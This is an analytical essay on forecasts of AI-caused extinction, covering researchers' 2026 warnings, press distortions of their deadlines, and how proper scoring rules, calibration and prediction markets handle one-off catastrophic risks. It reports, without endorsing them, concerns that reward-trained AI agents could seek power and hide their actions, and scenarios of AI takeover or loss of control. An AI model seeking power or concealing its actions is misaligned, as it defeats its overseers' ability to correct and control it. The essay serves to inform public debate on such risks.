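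The 3% and the 5% are compatible. A researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of eventually destroying humanity and still worry most about the fake videos people are sharing today. The question about the greatest worry measures priorities and gives almost no information about how likely extinction is, by 2030 or any other date. Probabilities can show the diversity of opinion very well if the researchers publish the whole range of answers, but the press usually reports only the median.

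Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyze the questions carefully before answering, and points out that AI Impacts doesn't ask them to justify their predictions. The tournament's organizers did ask participants for written reasons, and gave prizes for good ones. Participants also worked in teams for months. Even so, the experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters, and neither group persuaded the other to move much.

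## Dated warnings by researchers, executives and officials

Survey respondents all answer the same question, but people who speak out on their own choose which harm to warn about, what deadline to set and whether to give a number. In September 2026, a resignation at Anthropic prompted many AI researchers to speak out within days. Their statements differed far more than the headlines suggested, and none predicted that AI would cause human extinction by a given date.

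### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Welch, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*), and many headlines picked up the line.

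This warning gives no probability. It describes what other people believe, and someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could agree with all of it. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an even nearer date, saying that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. He again gave no probability, and loss of control is a different harm from extinction.

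Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon within an hour and a half, calling Coxon correct and estimating a more than 10% chance that all humans would die within a decade, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Coxon's deadline was about 2030, while ten years from Hubinger's post is September 2036. Hubinger's estimate is a minimum, so it is compatible with 11% or 60%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning a way to make it pursue the goals its developers intend. In the post as quoted in Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Hubinger doesn't say whether his estimate assumes that companies keep up their present pace.

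The next day Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, announced he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit board. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In a footnote, he put this risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These are probabilities of losing control, not of extinction. He thought that most people "could die" if AI developers permanently lost control of a superintelligence, so even mass death was only a possible result.

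Others were less specific. Anna Wang, who had moved to Anthropic from Google DeepMind, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction, but thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, which leaves open whether he accepts the deadline.

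In a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said there was at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction. The Reuters report on this, which the Jerusalem Post ran as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, gives no deadline.

At a summit in India on October 23, Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity at One in* (2026). In a Guardian essay the month before, he had given the same chance of an AI takeover, with no time limit in that passage. A takeover might leave many people alive or happen after 2036, so the October figure should normally be lower. Turner may have become more worried, or he may think that a takeover would come soon and kill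 everyone. Or perhaps "one in three" expresses his general sense of danger, whichever event he is discussing. He called the estimate an intuitive judgment, which fits the last explanation best.

Some statements from the same weeks sound like extinction forecasts but don't predict deaths by a particular date. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told a US Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028, which is a forecast of what AI will be able to do. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) marked the first anniversary that month of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book of the same name. The book predicts extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI, but gives no date.

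| Speaker | Event | Deadline | Probability | Condition | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | None ("could") | None stated | Warning |
| Coxon, as reported | AI is out of control | End of 2027 | None ("could") | None stated | Warning |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | September 2036 | Over 10% | None stated | Probability |
| Christiano, September | Irreversible loss of control | September 2027 | 4% | None | Probability |
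| Christiano, September | Irreversible loss of control | September 2029 | 15% | None | Probability |
| Nanda | Extinction | None | At least 10% | None stated | Probability |
| Turner, October | AI kills everyone | October 2036 | One in three | None stated | Probability |
| Kokotajlo | AI research is automated | End of 2028 | About 50% | None stated | Probability, but of a capability |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | None | None | Somebody builds superhuman AI | Prediction |

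Only Hubinger and Turner gave a probability of extinction by a date, and both dates are in 2036. The table contains no scenarios, which are the remaining kind of statement. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*.

### Christiano's estimates from September to November

Christiano gave several figures within ten weeks and explained them well enough to show how they fit together. In September he expected the annual risk to rise. He gave 4% for the first year and 15% for all three, which implies that, after a safe first year, the risk over the next two would be about 11.5%, or 6% a year.

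Christiano's reason was that companies may soon automate AI research completely. AI systems that do research would then build better ones, and within six months the field could make more algorithmic progress than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He was very unsure when full automation would come, and thought it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. Developers also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, and he feared this could motivate the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing.

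On November 16 Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (transcript in Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turned this comparison into an estimate. But the comparison also fits his September estimate of 4%, which is closer to 10% than to 1% as a ratio, since 4% is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%. Christiano probably had raised his estimate, because he also said the danger had gone from hypothetical to severe, and he pointed to hundreds of new mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. But the remark doesn't show whether he had raised it to 5% or 12%.

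He added that the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers went at full speed without precautions. In the same interview he gave superintelligence "maybe a 1/3 chance" of arriving within a year if the industry did not slow down. If only a superintelligence could take over, the risk without precautions would also have to be below a third.

A week earlier, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano had reportedly put the risk of a takeover within three years at close to 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). A reader who missed that condition would think his three-year estimate had more than tripled since September, but the two figures can be consistent. For example, if he gave a 20% chance that companies fail to act and a 6% risk of takeover if they do act, his overall estimate would be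 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 6%, or about 15%, which was his September figure.

### Errors in retelling

The most serious error in retellings of Hubinger's forecast concerns its deadline. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) correctly quotes him as saying "within the next decade", but a few lines later restates the forecast as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. The summary of paddo's article similarly changes the deadline to "this decade".

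Restating Hubinger's ten-year forecast as one for the end of 2030 changes it a great deal. If the original figure is exactly 10% and the hazard rate is steady, only about 4.4% of risk falls before the end of 2030. If the risk comes late, the risk by that date could be under 1%. Someone who believed in 10% by the end of 2030 and expected the same hazard rate to continue would give about 22% by September 2036, more than double the original figure. The restated forecast also comes due almost six years too early, so people may celebrate the forecast's failure on New Year's Day 2031, when the original still has more than half its time to run.

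News coverage can also drop a deadline altogether. Fox Business kept the ten years in the headline of McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, but left them out of the title shown in browser tabs and search results, "Senior Anthropic official admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent". The word "admits" makes a personal belief sound like a fact the company had been hiding.

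Some news coverage of Coxon's statement dropped the "could" or the attribution. Welch's headline attributed the warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade to Coxon himself, although the post described the beliefs of the people building AI. In the summary of *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026), TMZ promised to reveal "how much time we have left", as if the date were known. The Associated Press was more careful in its report in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and attributed the belief to some of the people working on AI.

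Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, argues that editors should keep such qualifying words in headlines and explain whether a probability is a judgment or the output of a model. The article also says, correctly, that extinction within four years is not "established science", though neither Coxon nor Hubinger had said it was.

Coverage of a warning can also change the harm it describes. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, cites Christiano's statement about loss of control in support of a headline about extinction. Zeteo's headline says nine experts warn that AI "could kill us all very soon", but one of the nine, Wolfe, had declined to give any probability of extinction.

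Some distortions make a forecast sound less alarming. Scribner opens by reporting that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. That phrase could describe a chance of one in a billion, but Hubinger had said more than one in ten.

### Two warnings from 2023

In a television interview in June 2023, Matt Clifford, an adviser to the British prime minister, said that AI could help people create biological or cyber weapons that "could kill many humans, not all humans", given how capable he expected models to be in two years. Some headlines gave the impression that the world had two years to save itself. Clifford said the headlines did not reflect his views.

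June 2025 passed without an AI-made disaster on that scale. This is little evidence against Clifford's forecast, because his two years applied to what AI models would be capable of, and people may be able to make a weapon without ever making or using one. On capability, he was not far off. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Clifford expected more than a possibility that could not be ruled out, so his forecast was not clearly right either.

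Also in June 2023, the Yale School of Management's Chief Executive Leadership Institute polled 119 chief executives at a meeting. CNN reported that 42% of them said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, with 8% choosing five years and 34% choosing ten. The other 58% said it could never happen.

These percentages are shares of executives, not probabilities of extinction. An executive who thought AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying humanity by 2033 could honestly have answered that it "could" do so. The five-year period ends in June 2028 and the ten-year period in June 2033. If the first date passes without extinction, the 8% will not have been wrong, because they said only that AI could destroy humanity by then. The poll does show that in mid-2023 many business leaders took the idea seriously and a majority dismissed it entirely.

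### Why insiders' estimates might carry information

People inside AI companies can test unreleased systems and hear what colleagues say in private, while outsiders cannot. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, and replies from Hubinger, Wang and Turner gave this some support. Before September, an outsider could reasonably have thought such fears were rare among the people building the systems.

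Some of them also gave up jobs or pay to speak out. Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, though paddo notes that he left before his first shares had vested, so he gave up future pay rather than wealth he already held. Kokotajlo told the senators that he had left OpenAI partly so that he could speak more freely. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving, although he didn't have to give up any to write this.

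A common objection is that frightening warnings are good marketing because they make the products sound powerful. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that the warnings came as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But Coxon's posts suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, which a marketing department would be unlikely to want. The employees in Palisade's videos also said their fears were sincere. As Paddo says, the objection is stronger against executives such as Amodei, who can agree with a critic and go on building without giving anything up.

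People who give something up to issue a warning are probably sincere, but they can still be wrong. *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026) argues that people like Coxon have absorbed a distorted picture from their surroundings. This would explain why so many insiders agree. If they all formed their views by talking to one another, agreement among nine of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent witnesses. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could reach so definite a conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had joined Anthropic only that summer and had not worked on alignment, but he had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI. Bremmer's complaint also doesn't apply to Hubinger, whose job is alignment.

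Self-selection is a bigger problem. Staff who agreed with Coxon's viral post had more reason to reply than those who thought it exaggerated. If AI companies employed 5,000 researchers and only 2% of them thought extinction was a real danger this decade, that would still be 100 people, far more than the nine on Zeteo's list. Selection could also work the other way, because people who find the danger intolerable may refuse to work at these companies, and those who stay have a financial reason to keep quiet. Both effects are plausible, and public posts cannot show which is larger, so surveys are a better guide to how common the belief is.

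### Whether a personal p(doom) means anything

Shendruk objects to putting numbers on the risk and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign." A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain can draw on physics and long records, but AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no past frequency on which to base an estimate. Shendruk quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches better than anyone else's.

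Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer and one of the best-known people to estimate the risk, put it at between 10% and 20% on CNN in August 2026. In the same interview, he said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" from gut feeling. A month later, he told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate.

The undated figures in circulation support the critics. Scribner lists 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Amodei. Shendruk gives Musk 10% to 30%, and adds over 80% from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Such figures often concern different harms. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction, but Scribner describes Amodei's range as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome". Benthall mocks the phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", used by the Anthropic researcher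 Samuel Marks, and asks what could be similarly bad. Permanent disempowerment is one possible answer, but readers have to guess whether Marks meant that.

Christiano explains in a footnote that he gave the numbers to state his own beliefs and to show roughly how big he thinks the problem is. He did not claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates. Words convey such beliefs poorly, since "a meaningful risk" could mean 1% to one reader and 40% to another. On this view, a personal probability is useful even without data behind it, because it lets other people see how much they disagree and whether the speaker's beliefs are consistent. For example, readers can question Turner's two figures of one in three only because he gave numbers.

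Critics who reject the numbers also need an estimate of their own. Hamiel calls Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous", which implies a probability close to zero, and there is no record of past cases to support that either. The computer scientist Yann LeCun says any guess is a wild one, but also that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, which is itself a rough estimate. The lack of data is a reason for everyone to be less confident, including those who think the risk is tiny.

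Davila Montenegro suggests that credible forecasters should state their assumptions and which observations would change their forecasts. Christiano comes closest, since he describes a mechanism, gives two deadlines and revised his view after new results. But his account gives no reason to prefer 4% to 1% or 20%. Hubinger, Nanda, Hinton and Amodei also all put the lower end of their estimates at 10%. People may choose that round number because it sounds serious without sounding hysterical, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the risk is near 10%.

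How much the warnings should change an outsider's estimate of the risk depends on how likely insiders would be to give them if the danger were small. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that AI poses a serious risk of extinction by 2036, and that insiders would be 90% likely to sound the alarm if it did. If insiders would be 60% likely to sound the alarm even without such a risk, because these jobs attract worried people, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the 5% rises to about 7%. If they would be only 9% likely to sound it without such a risk, the ratio is 10 and the 5% rises to about 34%. Safety researchers had been resigning with similar warnings for two years before Coxon did, when AI systems were much weaker, which suggests that the lower ratio is closer to the truth.

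## Scoring a forecast once its deadline has passed

Suppose we treat Evan Hubinger's ten-year forecast of extinction as exactly 10%, and people are still alive when its deadline passes in September 2036. Their survival would neither refute nor confirm the forecast, because forecasts of 0.1%, 10% and 40% all make survival the likelier outcome. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Any other forecast just scores somewhat better or worse than the alternatives.

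In *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander asks who will have been right if AI has not killed everyone by 2100, those who gave it a 3% chance or those who gave it 0.4%. He thinks that outcome would be little evidence either way. Scoring rules can quantify how strong the evidence is.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let *p* be the stated probability, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the two most common scores like this:

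Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both penalties, so lower is better. Some authors double the Brier score or reverse the signs, but the rankings stay the same. Among forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Many simple rules are not proper. If the penalty were the gap between *p* and *y*, someone who believed the risk was 10% would expect a penalty of 0.18 for reporting 10% but only 0.10 for reporting 0%. Everyone who thought extinction less likely than not would then do best to report 0%. In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed squaring the gap to stop forecasters from gaming their scores.

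To see why squaring works, let *q* be the forecaster's true belief. The expected Brier penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster controls only the (*p* − *q*)² part of the expected penalty, the squared difference between the probability they believe and the one they report. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. If the forecaster believes the probability is 10%, reporting 10% gives an expected penalty of 0.09, while reporting either 0% or 20% gives 0.10.

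The expected logarithmic penalty is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its derivative with respect to *p* is (*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above it, so the expected penalty is again lowest at *p* = *q*. Both proofs assume that forecasters receive their penalty under either outcome, which is false if one of the outcomes kills them.

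Forecasters who are torn between several probabilities should report the weighted average. Someone torn evenly between a risk of 0.1% and one of 20% should say about 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the logarithmic score gives such a person reason to pick the higher end of the range, because it penalizes underestimates so severely. But a footnote to their essay correctly gives the mean as the answer. The mean can still look alarming, since here it is about a hundred times the lower estimate.

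The two scores treat small probabilities very differently. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, note that the Brier score depends on absolute differences between forecasts and the logarithmic score on relative ones. If the true chance of an earthquake is 0.1%, a forecaster who calls it impossible will on average get a better Brier score than one who says 0.3%. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who calls an event impossible gets an infinite penalty if it happens. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the logarithmic score for this reason, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

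Logarithmic scoring heavily penalizes a forecast that gives a tiny probability to an event that then happens. This is of little use for extinction forecasts, because the heavy penalty applies only if humanity goes extinct. If humanity survives, the penalties for forecasts of 0.1% and one in a million differ by only 0.001.

Some scholars want scoring rules that penalize underestimates of extinction risk more than overestimates, since missing a real threat is far worse than a false alarm. Karger and colleagues reject this because forecasters would then inflate their numbers, and readers could no longer tell what the forecasters believed. Policymakers can take the stakes into account after they receive an honest probability.

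### Two forecasters and a safe deadline

Forecaster A gave extinction by some date a 10% chance, and forecaster B gave it 0.1%. The date has passed without extinction. The table adds forecaster C, who gave it 90%.

| Forecaster | Extinction | Survival | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty | Likelihood ratio in favor of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.105 | 1.11 |
| B | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.001 | – |
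| C | 90% | 10% | 0.81 | 2.303 | 9.99 |

The outcome is only weak evidence for B over A. B gave it a probability of 0.999 and A gave it 0.9, so the likelihood ratio is 0.999 / 0.9, or 1.11. A reader who began undecided between A and B should now be about 53% confident in B. Subtracting the logarithmic penalties gives the same result, since the difference is 0.104, the natural logarithm of 1.11. A's Brier penalty is ten thousand times B's, but that ratio is misleading because both penalties are close to zero.

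C has done much worse. Survival was about ten times as likely on B's view as on C's, so a reader who was undecided between the two should now be 91% confident in B. This does not refute C, since events with a 10% chance are common. But if a second deadline passed safely with the same forecasts, the ratio would rise to about 100, and few people would still believe C. Most of the warnings of September 2026 were much closer to A's forecast than to C's.

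### How many deadlines would settle it

If deadlines are independent, the chances of surviving them multiply and, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains, the logarithmic penalties add up. Survival favors B over A by at least 20 to 1 once 1.11^*n* ≥ 20, where *n* is the number of deadlines passed. Since ln 20 / ln 1.11 is about 28.7, this takes 29 deadlines. A would have given a 4.7% chance of surviving all 29, and B 97%. With one deadline every ten years, this would take 290 years.

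Deciding between the groups in the 2022 tournament would take even longer. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, so survival to 2100 would favor the superforecasters by a ratio of 1.03. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would require survival through 113 such periods, each most of a century long.

We can also use a safe record to estimate an upper limit on the risk, without comparing forecasters. If the annual risk is a constant *h*, the chance of *n* years without the event is (1 − *h*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*h*, because ln 20 is close to 3. Medical researchers use the same arithmetic, called the "rule of three", for side effects. If none of *n* patients in a trial has a given side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*,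 which recommends the rule for samples of more than 30.

Under the rule of three, it takes 300 event-free years to conclude with 95% confidence that a yearly risk is below 1%. If the risk were 1% a year, humanity would have a 4.9% chance of lasting that long. Four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is too few for the rule of three, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53% a year. Nearly every published estimate is far below that limit, including Paul Christiano's estimate of a 4% risk of losing control of AI within the next year.

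Even 300 safe years would be weaker evidence about the risk from AI than a trial with 300 patients would be about the risk from a drug. The patients all take the same drug, but AI systems change from year to year, so safe years with weak systems are poor evidence about how safe strong ones will be.

### Deadlines that depend on one another

The count of 29 assumes that each deadline is a separate test. If 29 researchers each give a 10% chance of extinction by 2036, a single outcome will test all their forecasts, so it would be a mistake to count 29 separate failures if humanity survives.

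Forecasts with different dates can overlap too. If A makes a new ten-year forecast of 10% every January from 2027 to 2055, the 29 forecasts together cover only the 38 years from 2027 to 2064. At steady hazard rates, surviving all 38 years would favor B by about 1.5 to 1, not the 20 to 1 we would get by treating the forecasts as independent.

The risks in separate periods may share a cause. Whether advanced AI systems tend to turn against people may depend on facts about how developers train them that stay the same for decades. Suppose A and B agree that if AI is hostile in this way, each decade carries a 50% risk of extinction, and that otherwise there is no risk. A thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is hostile, and B thinks there is a 0.2% chance. Their forecasts for the first decade are still 10% and 0.1%. But A now thinks the chance of surviving any number of decades is at least 80%,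 because that is the chance that AI is harmless, so the likelihood ratio in favor of B never exceeds 1.25, however many decades pass safely.

The count of 29 would still hold if A reconsidered after each safe decade and gave the next one 10% again. The chance of surviving the whole run is the product of the chances of surviving each decade given survival of the earlier ones, whether or not the decades are independent. In the example above, however, one safe decade would lower A's probability that AI is hostile from 20% to 11%, and A's forecast for the next decade from 10% to 5.6%. Someone who repeats 10% through 29 safe decades must believe that new dangers keep arising, for instance because each generation of AI brings a new risk.

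### Calibration and the single event

People often judge forecasters by calibration, the match between their probabilities and how often the events they forecast happen. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines a set of forecasts as calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. For example, a hundred forecasts of 10% are calibrated if ten of the events happen.

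This definition of calibration, which requires the probabilities to add up to the number of events that happen, doesn't work for a single forecast. The sum is then just *p*, and the number of events is either 0 or 1, so only forecasts of 0% and 100% could count as calibrated. A forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance would fail whatever happened, while one who recklessly declared survival certain would pass if humanity survived. Calibration is therefore a property of groups of forecasts, but extinction from AI can happen only once.

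*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) discusses other probabilities given for one-off events. Barack Obama described the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the house American troops raided in 2011 as "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden was there, but that can't show whether 55% was a better estimate than 80%. Angelina Jolie's doctors estimated that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer because of a faulty gene. They could check this figure against other women with the same mutation, but not against Jolie herself, because she had a preventive double mastectomy, which changed the risk. A forecast of AI extinction may also change the risk by leading people to take precautions, and there are no other civilizations on record to check it against.

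One-off probabilities can still be meaningful. Scott Alexander defends them in the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree in principle but object to basing policy on estimates this unreliable.

### Pooling extinction with other rare events

One proposed remedy is to pool a person's extinction forecasts with their forecasts of other unlikely events, such as coups, bank failures and major earthquakes. A few hundred such forecasts would show whether events the person calls 1% likely happen about one time in a hundred.

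Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for the honest forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

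These figures are correct for ordinary track records, but a well-designed test would need far fewer questions. The figures are so large because the two people forecast different events and 99% of those events are not rare, so luck on everyday questions outweighs the small difference between the forecasters. If both answered the same questions, and only about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under either score. Gross exaggeration would take even fewer to detect. If someone gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened, that would already be evidence, by the rule of three, that their forecasts were too high.

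The rarer an event is, the more forecasts it takes to test which probability is more accurate. Serafini and colleagues compared earthquake forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% across 10,000 independent cells of a map. When the true probability was 0.1%, the data were too weak to favor either forecast 79% of the time under the Brier score and 70% under the logarithmic score. When it was 0.033%, the data were too weak about 85% of the time under both scores. Telling a one-in-a-thousand extinction risk from a one-in-a-million risk by this method would take thousands of unrelated questions about equally unlikely events.

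Existing track records contain few questions about rare events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that the tournaments in which superforecasters proved themselves used questions whose writers expected a probability between 10% and 90%. They accept that the benefit of superforecasting methods may shrink toward zero as events get rarer, but say nobody knows at what point this happens.

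The main problem with pooling, even in a bigger pool, is that the other events may have little in common with extinction from AI. Imagine a forecaster who gives 10% to each of a hundred events, of which ninety are political crises and ten are AI catastrophes. Ten of the crises happen and none of the AI catastrophes do. Ten of the hundred events happened, so the pool is perfectly calibrated, and it would be even if the true chance of each AI catastrophe were one in a billion. Checking the AI forecasts separately avoids this but leaves only ten forecasts. If those events were independent and each had a 10% chance, there would still be a 35% chance that none happened.

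In a similar example from Narayanan and Kapoor, an excellent election forecaster announces without evidence that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe this, because skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting aliens. Pooling a person's forecasts can still show that they routinely give one-in-a-thousand events a 10% chance, which is a good reason to distrust their extinction forecast too. But a good pooled record is much weaker evidence that the extinction forecast is right.

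### What a scorable forecast must state

Extinction can't be repeated, but forecasters can avoid ambiguity. A forecast with a near deadline should first specify the harm, such as deaths or loss of control, and say whether AI must cause it directly. It should also state any condition, such as no slowdown in development, because the forecast is void if the condition fails.

A forecast of harm has to set a threshold for that harm. Höltgen notes that even a forecast of rain depends on choices about how much water counts and where to measure it. A forecast that a tenth of humanity will die also has to specify the period in which the deaths must occur, because a slow decline over a century is a different event from a plague.

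A forecasting question can have a precise threshold and still fail to measure what matters. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The combined forecast of more than 1,300 people was 96%. But the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the 96% but thought it meant little for policy.

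Someone must decide whether the event has happened, which is trivial for extinction but can be very hard for lesser harms. After a war in which AI systems chose many of the targets, people would argue for years about whether AI had caused the deaths. The 2022 tournament named Nick Bostrom to judge its question about the arrival of AGI, and called for a substitute in case he was dead or unwilling. Christiano named no judge for the estimates of irreversible loss of control, the first of which comes due in September 2027.

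A forecast should give an exact date, because people retelling it can easily change "within the next decade" to "this decade". It should also give a single probability. Hubinger's "over 10%" cannot be scored as it stands, because if humanity survives, the Brier penalty would be 0.012 for a forecast of 11% and 0.36 for a forecast of 60%.

Finally, the forecast should include probabilities for dates before the deadline. The steady and late forecasts both put the risk over ten years at 10%, but their cumulative probabilities after seven years are 7.1% and 1.4%, so survival to that point favors the late forecast by 1.06 to 1. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the continuous ranked probability score, which scores such forecasts by adding up the Brier penalties over all possible dates. With one check a year, the total penalties after ten years without extinction are 0.039 for the steady forecast and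 0.018 for the late one.

Both forecasts give the same 90% probability of survival to year 10, so the likelihood ratio at that point is exactly 1, and ten safe years are not evidence for the late forecast despite its better total. The dates in between matter more for showing how much of the predicted danger has already passed, and therefore what survival implies for later decades. They also expose inconsistencies. Karger and colleagues warn that people sometimes assign a lower probability to a war within three years than to a war in a particular one of those years.

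A forecast that met all these requirements might read: "AI systems will directly cause the deaths of at least 10% of the people alive on January 1, 2027, within some five-year period that ends by December 31, 2036. A majority of three named epidemiologists or their appointed successors will decide whether this has happened. The probability that it happens is 0.5% by the end of 2030, 2% by the end of 2033, and 4% by the end of 2036."

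## Markets, bets and other rewards for forecasts of extinction

Even a precise forecast is of little use if the forecaster has no reason to think hard about it. On ordinary questions, organizers can pay for accuracy through a proper scoring rule or a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Neither works for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the reward. The main alternatives are to pay the pessimist in advance or to pay forecasters for predicting one another's answers.

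### Winnings that nobody can collect

In a simple prediction market, a YES share pays $1 if the event happens and a NO share pays $1 if it does not. One of each always pays $1 in total, so when YES costs 20 cents, NO costs about 80. Traders who think the event is more than 20% likely buy YES and the others buy NO, which is why people read a price of 20 cents as a 20% probability.

Suppose traders can bet on extinction by 2030, and all of them think the risk is 20%. A trader with 80 cents can keep the cash or buy a NO share, which pays $1 if humanity survives. If humanity goes extinct, both the cash and the share are worthless. Buying the share is therefore the better choice whatever the risk, even at 99 cents. A YES share pays only when its owner is dead. If traders care only about their winnings, they will buy NO until YES costs next to nothing, and the market will show a 1% risk even though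 every trader believes it is 20%.

A YES buyer can still profit by reselling the share before the deadline, for example after alarming news. Eliezer Yudkowsky used this in a market about whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030 on Manifold, where people trade with play money. The market cancels in 2027, so traders can profit only from changes in the price. Around the start of 2025 it stood at 13%, while an ordinary Manifold market on almost the same question stood at 5%. The difference in incentives may explain the gap, but Yudkowsky's market may also have attracted more people who share his views.

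Metaculus users state probabilities and earn points for accuracy instead of trading shares, but they too can be rewarded only if humanity survives. If a forecaster believes the risk is *q*, reports *p*, and receives a logarithmic penalty only if humanity survives, the expected penalty is −(1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). This is lowest at *p* = 0 for any *q* below 1.

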